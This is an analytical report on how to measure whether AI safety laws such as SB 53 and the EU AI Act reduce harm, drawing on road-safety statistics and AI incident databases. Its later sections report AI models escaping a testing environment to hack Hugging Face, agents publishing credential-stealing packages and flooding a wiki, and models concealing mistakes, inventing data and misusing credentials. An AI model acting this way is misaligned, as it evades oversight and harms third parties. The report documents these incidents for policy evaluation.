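# Measuring whether AI safety regulations reduce harm after they pass

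## What an evaluation of a safety rule has to show

An evaluation of a safety rule tests whether the rule reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it. Few researchers have attempted one for AI yet, because the rules are so recent. California's law on the most powerful AI models took effect in January 2026, laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union is phasing in its AI Act until 2028.

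Road-safety researchers have worked on the same problem for much longer. Each time governments cracked down on speeding, required seat belts, tightened drink-driving laws or changed speed limits, researchers argued over how much of the later change in deaths the measure had caused. The effect is hard to isolate because people drive more from one decade to the next, cars and hospitals improve, and the police revise how they record crashes. These difficulties are worse for AI rules, since AI use grows faster than traffic ever did and the products change within months.

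Much of the reasoning that follows goes back to *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, a 1968 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross. On 23 December 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding in Connecticut would lose their licence for at least thirty days. Road deaths in the state fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown. The paper is mostly about what else could have caused the fall.

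### Harm, compliance and cost

Evidence that people obeyed a rule doesn't show that harm fell. Connecticut suspended 231 licences for speeding in the first half of 1955 and 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Campbell and Ross took this increase as good evidence that the state had put its crackdown on speeding into effect, but they used other evidence to study deaths. An AI developer could publish every document that a law requires while its models kept doing as much damage as before. Compliance still matters, because if no firm changed anything after a rule came in, something else must have caused any fall in harm.

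Judging whether a rule was worth the burden it imposed requires an estimate of the harm it prevented. Campbell and Ross thought that Connecticut's crackdown often seemed to place a heavy burden on people there, but that few would object if it really saved forty lives a year. Even a sound estimate of the lives saved does not settle the question, since a rule can prevent some harm and still impose too great a burden.

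California's law is harder to evaluate because reducing harm is not its only purpose, or even its most immediate one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Such a law could succeed for years by revealing information that regulators lacked, without preventing any injuries in that time. An evaluator should state in advance which of these outcomes the study tests; this report is concerned with harm.

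### The counterfactual

The effect of a safety rule is the harm that occurred minus the counterfactual harm, which is the harm that would have occurred without the rule. Only the harm that occurred can be observed. Suppose a country had 100 serious AI incidents in the year before a rule and 115 in the year after, but would have had 130 in that second year without it. The rule prevented 15 incidents, although comparing the two years shows an increase of 15.

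Every evaluation design estimates how much harm there would have been without the rule. Some researchers project the earlier trend forward. Others use a comparison group of people, firms or places outside the rule. A plain before-and-after comparison uses the figure from the year before the rule as its estimate, so it assumes that nothing except the rule would have changed the number.

For AI rules, the counterfactual has to include what companies would have done voluntarily. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, the California legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made it an industry practice to write and publish safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's effect should therefore be measured against a world in which voluntary frameworks continued. It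 is hard to know whether those frameworks would have improved with experience or weakened under competition, and the estimated effect of the law could depend on which is assumed.

### What goes into an incident count

The figure most likely to reach the newspapers is the number of recorded incidents, and it is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

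Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or chatbot conversations. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of harmful events that are recorded. By definition, the number of recorded harmful events equals exposure times the harm rate times the reporting rate.

In an invented chatbot market, a safety rule works, and the harm rate falls by 30% in the year after it passes. Over the same year, chatbot use doubles, as it would have without the rule, and the rule's reporting duties raise the reporting rate by half.

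| | Year before the rule | Year after, with the rule | Year after, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Share of events recorded | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 420 | 400 |

Recorded incidents rise from 200 to 420, a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.1. The rule has prevented 600 of the 2,000 harmful events that would otherwise have occurred, yet someone reading only the public record could conclude that harm has doubled. Given these changes in exposure and reporting, the harm rate would have to fall by more than two thirds before recorded incidents fell.

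The last column can also mislead in a less obvious way. A researcher might have a perfect comparison group, a neighbouring country where chatbot use also doubled but no rule was passed. The neighbour recorded 400 incidents and the country with the rule recorded 420, so the researcher concludes that the rule made things 5% worse. The comparison accounts for exposure, which grew equally in both countries, but not for reporting, because the rule itself improved reporting.

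Dividing the change in the count by the changes in exposure and reporting gives the correct change in the harm rate: 2.1 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.7, a fall of 30%. This requires separate measurements of exposure and reporting, and the result is only as accurate as the less accurate of the two. From the same record, a researcher who believes that the reporting rate rose by a quarter would infer a 16% fall in the harm rate, while one who believes that it doubled would infer a fall of about 48%. Traffic researchers like to work with deaths partly because nearly every road death enters an official record. Few AI outcomes are recorded that completely.

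Exposure is also hard to measure. Traffic researchers count vehicle miles. When the death toll was disappointing in the summer of 1956, Connecticut officials pointed out that drivers had covered 100 million more miles without an increase in deaths. For AI, the unit might be users, conversations, hours or tasks that a system completes on its own, and each choice gives a different harm rate. The rate is also an average over very different users and products. If more children start using chatbots, it can rise even though no product has become less safe, just as deaths per mile can rise when more teenagers drive. Some rules also work by reducing exposure. A rule that forces a dangerous product off the market may prevent a good deal of harm without changing the harm rate of the remaining products, so an evaluation should report total harm alongside the rate.

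### Rival explanations

Suppose an evaluator has measured all three factors properly and the harm rate did fall after the rule. The rule may still not be the cause. Campbell and Ross listed six threats to a simple before-and-after comparison, some under technical names, for which plainer ones serve here:

- Other events: something else happened between the two measurements. An unusually dry year would have meant fewer accidents from rain and snow.
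- Secular trend: a long-run rise or fall was under way before the rule and would have gone on without it. Deaths per mile driven had been falling for years, presumably because roads and medical care were improving.
- The effect of measuring and publicising: the first measurement changes behaviour by itself. News of a record death toll may make drivers more careful the next year, whatever the police do.
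- Change in the measuring instrument: the harm stays the same and the yardstick moves. Researchers estimated miles driven from petrol sales, so when cars began to burn more fuel per mile, the estimated mileage went up and the death rate per mile appeared to drop.
- Chance instability: small numbers jump about. A fall of an eighth in the road deaths of a single township would impress nobody.
- Regression to the mean: a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one, whatever anyone does. Connecticut acted after its worst year of the decade, so 1956 was likely to look better in any case.

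Tests of statistical significance address only chance instability, not other rival explanations for a fall in harm. As Campbell and Ross pointed out, regression to the mean can also produce a "statistically significant" fall. This is a particular worry for safety laws because legislators tend to act after something has gone badly wrong, such as a year of unusually high accident figures.

An evaluation of an AI safety rule should also check whether the way harm is recorded has changed. Campbell and Ross warned that social reforms very often come with changes to record-keeping, and that the combination rules out valid conclusions. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the job of counting them passed from the local police to the national civil service. In Chicago, most recorded crime rates rose sharply after a police reform, presumably because reporting became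 more complete. California's AI law fits this pattern closely. It created both the safety duties and the state's channel for reporting incidents, so there is no earlier series of comparable reports.

A rule can also look weaker than it is because of diffusion, when its effect spreads to the comparison group. Campbell and Ross suggested that drivers in neighbouring states may have slowed down too, which would make Connecticut's improvement look smaller. The same could happen with AI rules, because a developer that makes its model safer to satisfy one state will probably ship the same model in all the others.

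Campbell and Ross took a fairly permissive view of problems like these. They held that "any experiment is valid until proven invalid", and that the lack of random assignment is no objection until a critic can name a plausible rival explanation and the direction in which it would push the result. In return, they expected the investigator to search hard for such explanations. The approach suits road deaths, where decades of figures show what ordinary variation looks like. It is less suited to AI, because nobody has watched the harm for long enough to know which rival explanations are plausible, and failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exists.

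### The AI rules open to evaluation

The three American state laws are very similar. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect first, on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, it covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

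The California law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time is outside the definition. An evaluator who counted only catastrophes might well find none either before or after the law.

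New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Senate's text has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The clearest difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

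Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on the same day as New York's law and also covers catastrophic risks from frontier models. It introduces a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028. Law firms disagree on whether other duties also start then. DLA Piper (2026) mentions only the audits, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) give 2028 as the start of the duty to have a safety framework too. An evaluator would need to settle this from the Act itself, because the start dates determine which duties could have had any effect in 2027.

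Because the New York and Illinois laws share a start date, neither state can serve as an unregulated comparison for the other. There are also few unregulated companies to use as a comparison group. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world, because each has users in at least one of the three states.

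The EU's AI Act contains two sets of duties that an evaluator would treat separately. One set covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. These duties apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The safety requirements bind companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The accompanying code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which is not on California's list.

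Enforcement starts a year after the duty, so the rule's start could be dated to either August 2025 or August 2026. Campbell and Ross required the date of the change to be fixed independently of the data. A researcher who tries both dates and reports whichever shows the larger drop violates that condition.

The other set of duties, for "high-risk" systems, was to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed uses, which include recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament,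 one reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow.

Duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them. The duties address harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as unfair treatment in hiring or in applications for public benefits. These harms arise in ordinary decisions made in very large numbers, so a researcher could in principle measure how often they occur. The postponement also helps by giving researchers about a year from December 2026 to record how the stand-alone systems behave before the duties begin.

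Under the amended text from the Council of the EU, a system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems before the duties begin and to avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. In the first months, many of the decisions that an evaluator counts as "after the rule" will come from systems that the rule does not yet cover.

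## What AI incident records count and what they miss

Counts of AI harms have to start mostly from news reports. Companies rarely publish full records of what goes wrong with their products, and the laws that require them to report incidents to governments are new and narrow, with most of the reports kept confidential.

### Databases built from the news

Volunteers submit most of the articles in the AI Incident Database, which covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Human editors group the articles into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically, so the contents depend on what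 a fairly small group happens to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Mengesha and colleagues found 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents there, about six times as many incidents as in the volunteer database. Some of the difference is double counting. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after an injury can be recorded as a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the 77 matching entries contained only three individual cases.

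Even without duplicates, the number of entries is not the number of harmful events. One entry in the AI Incident Database may concern a single victim and another several hundred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the field has not settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

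A harmful event has to get through six stages to enter either database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases got through each stage, the database would hold one in 64. Mengesha and colleagues think the cases most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and in English, such as an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may never appear, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist notices the pattern. This is a problem for anyone evaluating the EU's rules on high-risk systems, which largely cover decisions of that kind.

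The databases also contain very few failures that companies found themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had exposed the other 95%. Companies probably catch far more than this suggests, since problems they find and fix quietly never reach the news. If a new rule made firms better at catching failures early, these databases would show little of that improvement.

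### Checking the news against collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based record can be compared with a fuller one. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

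The comparison covers 85 months according to the paper, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The news-based record had zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the news series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, with the news two months behind, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

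They also tested whether the news record could at least show what stage a problem had reached. They defined six phases, modeled on how health agencies track epidemics, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase based on the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

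That figure makes the news record look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put all of those months in the first phase. The DMV record was never in that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not have matched. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, which is still poor. Some of the disagreement must also come from the two records covering different events. The database includes incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas under a driver's supervision, while the DMV receives reports of collisions that newspapers would not cover. An evaluator of an AI law would face the same problem, because journalists don't choose stories by whether a law covers them.

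After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based incident database instead showed a small, statistically insignificant rise because the story attracted so much coverage.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by miles driven. Mileage figures covered December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat over these four years. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the period, which would be a large improvement if real. But the p-value was 0.274, so a slope at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time if there were no trend. The calculation also divides incidents from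 several places by miles from California alone. Abraham and colleagues thought the result suggested that the incidents reflected more driving, not more dangerous driving. The figures are compatible with that but are far from establishing it. Dividing California's own collision reports by California's miles would be a better test.

Most AI harms have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars (public bookmarks) that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. This measures programmers' interest in the software, which may have little to do with how many fake videos people make. They also adjusted for publicity, using Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but this estimate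 was also uncertain (p = 0.121), and people may search more because there have been more incidents. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how much publicity alone inflates the count.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that relies much less on the databases. An analyst starts with a narrow question, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and uses the news-based count mainly as a minimum estimate of harm.

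A question put to an incident database must specify the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many incidents with injury or property damage occurred per million miles driven by autonomous vehicles on American public roads in each calendar year. Careful wording helps but still leaves room for judgement. When three people checked a sample of database entries against a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, their average agreement on which entries fitted was only 0.56, measured by kappa.

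The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on each quantity, preferring a direct measurement from an authoritative source, then an estimate pieced together from partial sources, then a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree on one, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the final answer is no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

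For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues took the harm figures directly from the federal road-safety regulator, which recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They had to piece together mileage from an industry association's estimates and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and arrived at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes rose by a factor of 1.9 and miles by a factor of 3.3, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

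How much the crash rate fell depends heavily on Waymo's assumed share of the industry's miles. To estimate the industry's total from Waymo's miles, Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. The crash rate fell by more than half if the share was 49%, but by only about a fifth if it was 68%. It fell under both estimates, but measuring the size of the improvement would require the industry's actual mileage.

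The two trends together place the case in one of four categories:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-driving cars were classified as "mitigating" even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate a margin, and a computer draws many possible values within those margins and classifies each draw. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is nearly flat. For the cars, 91% of the draws were mitigating, 6.9% unclassifiable and 2.1% escalating. The 91% is less precise than it looks because the margins are the analyst's rough judgements.

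Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, using annual figures from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded data breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They thought the fall was probably noise, caused partly by changes in which organisations supplied data to Verizon. Exposure was also hard to measure, because it would have to include failed attacks, which mostly go unreported, so they left the case unclassified. This is a serious gap because cyberattacks are among the main dangers that the American state laws and the EU's code of practice address.

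An evaluator could use the method to check whether a harm rate fell after a rule, but not to estimate what the rate would have been without the rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a move from escalating to mitigating may indicate a successful intervention, but a long-term trend or one unusual year could also cause it. They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. The bias doesn't stay the same if the rule changes the reporting rate.

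### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports to governments could eventually give AI something like California's collision record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. How useful the reports are to an evaluator depends on who can read them and what the law counts as an incident.

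California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
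- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed, and it requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. New York's law uses the same definition, so its reports will have the same gaps.

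The public will see very little of what California collects. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports the office must submit to the legislature, gives the same date for the first summary.

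A yearly total without company names would be hard to use in an evaluation. Five years would produce five data points, and researchers could not match incidents to developers or to how much their models were used. The summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one, so a December incident may appear in the following year's figures. A total of zero could mean that developers had no incidents or that they failed to detect them. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

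The EU's AI Act has a broader definition in some respects. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to count as a serious incident. So is a serious breach of someone's rights, which California's definition doesn't include. Providers of high-risk systems will have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. They report to national authorities, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody is required to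 combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This was the kind of loss of control that supporters of SB 53, California's AI safety law, had worried about, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

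OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, but it's unclear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines the question. The only part of the Act's definition of a serious incident that plausibly fits is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the hack did no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the breach, though it released another of the models involved on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

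OpenAI did not report an earlier event to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded a software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office's count of serious incidents for 2026 therefore depends partly on how each company interprets that term, whose definition is unsettled. The Hugging Face breach easily fits the AI Incident Database's wider definition, which includes near-harm, so a researcher working from news reports would count an event that California's official total can leave out.

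California may soon change which incidents it counts. In August, OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems. An executive order has since directed a state agency to recommend an updated definition that covers loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report certain observable events, including a model's circumvention of its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not any harm follows. Such events would be easier to count consistently than ones that depend on a judgement about catastrophic risk. But if California widens the definition after the first annual summary, later totals will be comparable with the first only if the state also publishes how many of the later incidents meet the old definition.

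## When the rule changes how incidents are reported

A reporting duty can make a rule that works look harmful. In the invented chatbot market, recorded incidents more than doubled even though the rule had cut the harm rate. Conversely, a useless rule can appear to work if it reduces the number of recorded incidents by penalising companies for what they report or by narrowing what counts as an incident.

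Suppose a rule has no effect on harm, but the reporting rate drops from 20% to 12% because companies fear its fines. Out of 1,000 harmful events, the record will contain 120 instead of 200, so harm will appear to have fallen by 40%.

### Reports of child exploitation

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which it makes available to the police. Online companies already had to report abuse imagery, and in 2024 the federal REPORT Act required them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement too. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, trafficking reports rose by 323% between 2024 and 2025 and enticement reports by 158%. NCMEC attributes the rise in trafficking reports directly to the Act and considers the new figure a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had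 seldom reported. The number of reports alone therefore can't show whether the Act changed the amount of trafficking.

NCMEC's count of AI-related reports is harder to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had been checking the data it had collected to train its models against known abuse images, and it said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Some probably did not concern abuse material, since an Amazon spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company had deliberately set a matching threshold that produced many false positives.

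For months, people mistook AI-related reports to NCMEC for reports of AI-generated images, because its form has only one box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for several different things, including an AI-generated image, a user's attempt to make one and an old photograph found in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of them, or 78%. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

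Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is between 330,000 and 400,000, depending on how NCMEC rounded its figures. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024, so the comparable 2024 total is between about 36,000 and 67,000. AI-related reports from everyone else therefore grew five- to elevenfold, while the published totals grew 22-fold. That is still a large increase, but more than 133,000 of the remaining reports contained no explanation of how anyone had used AI.

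Other companies made the opposite mistake and flagged too few files as AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the files they received as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files had flagged just over 11,000. A law that made companies label their files properly could multiply their count by about fourteen even if the number of AI-generated files stayed the same.

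### How British police record injuries

British police forces have changed how they decide whether a road injury is serious. Officers used to judge this themselves, using an agreed definition. Under the newer systems, an officer selects the casualty's injuries from a list and the software assigns the severity. It always classes a broken collarbone or a deep cut as serious, and whiplash or bruising as slight.

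About half of English police forces adopted the main new system between the end of 2015 and early 2016. An early analysis, cited in the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, suggested that the new systems had added 5 to 15% to the national total of recorded serious injuries. A town that lowered its speed limits in the month its police force switched could have seen recorded serious injuries rise even if the new limits worked.

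The increase was large in London but slight in Durham, where the police already used a similar method and had few enough casualties to check each one closely. A single national correction would therefore be wrong for both places.

The Office for National Statistics developed a more detailed correction. A statistical model estimates the probability that the new system would have classed each non-fatal casualty as serious, and analysts add up the probabilities. Ten casualties, each with a probability of 0.3, count as three serious injuries. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* data set includes these probabilities for individual casualties back to 2004, so researchers can rebuild the series for any area.

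The correction assumes that the new systems changed the recorded severity of casualties but not their number, and that the effect was similar for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It seems fairly robust for the country as a whole. When the department added a year of data to the model, the national annual trends moved by less than 0.5%, but the adjusted figures for forces that had switched in 2019 moved by between 2 and 8%, with the largest change in Scotland. Northamptonshire's first injury-based data, for 2024, changed the model's results so much that the department treated the county as if it had never switched, pending further work. The correction is least reliable for places that have just changed systems, which is where someone evaluating a local measure would need it most.

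### Crashes that companies no longer have to report

US crash records for automated vehicles have a similar break. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. An amended version took effect on 16 June 2025.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compare the two versions of the order. Companies previously had to report every crash that involved a self-driving system. They must still report any such crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed or involves striking a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. They now have to report a milder crash only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved or if the self-driving vehicle did the striking. For example, a company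 no longer has to report a crash in which another car nudges its robotaxi at a red light and scratches the bumper. For driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, a tow-away alone no longer triggers a report. The new version also removed most duplicate reports of the same crash.

All of these changes lower the count, and mild crashes make up much of it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined the records to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers. It discarded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving or there had been no crash. IIHS (2026) judged 78% of the rest to be less severe than the crashes people usually report to the police. That left about 17 in every 100 unique records for the comparison.

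The break affects the fall in the self-driving crash rate that Mengesha and colleagues found between 2024 and 2025. Their crash records almost certainly come from the standing order, which IIHS describes as the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles, so the reporting definition narrowed in the middle of their second year. The 2025 count was 1,021, and the amendment would explain the whole fall only if it had excluded another 740 or so crashes. That seems a lot for half a year, but because so many of the recorded crashes are minor, the amendment could explain part of the improvement.

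The number of crashes reported under the order also depends on how each company learns of them. A manufacturer must report a crash once it receives notice of it, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that some manufacturers learn of crashes almost immediately from data their cars transmit, while others may hear only if the owner contacts them. A carmaker that installs better equipment for transmitting this data will report more crashes even if its cars have become no more dangerous. If an AI rule likewise covers only incidents that a company has discovered, a company afraid of penalties has a reason not to look for them.

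### OpenAI's six disclosures

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models concealed mistakes, invented data, used or sought credentials without permission, or sent files and messages where they should not have. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs.

The disclosures followed outside pressure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that the company acknowledged it had not made the episode public. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode fit neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms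 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI's public disclosures of safety incidents jumped in September 2026, more than eight months after California's SB 53 took effect. The jump doesn't show that misbehaviour rose, and the law probably wasn't the reason for the extra openness. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said that the step was voluntary and that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

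The dates are also a problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, before SB 53 was in force. Counting by disclosure date would place that incident after the law took effect. It is also unclear what counts as one incident, since one of the six reports covers 27 separate summaries into which a model had inserted unauthorised instructions.

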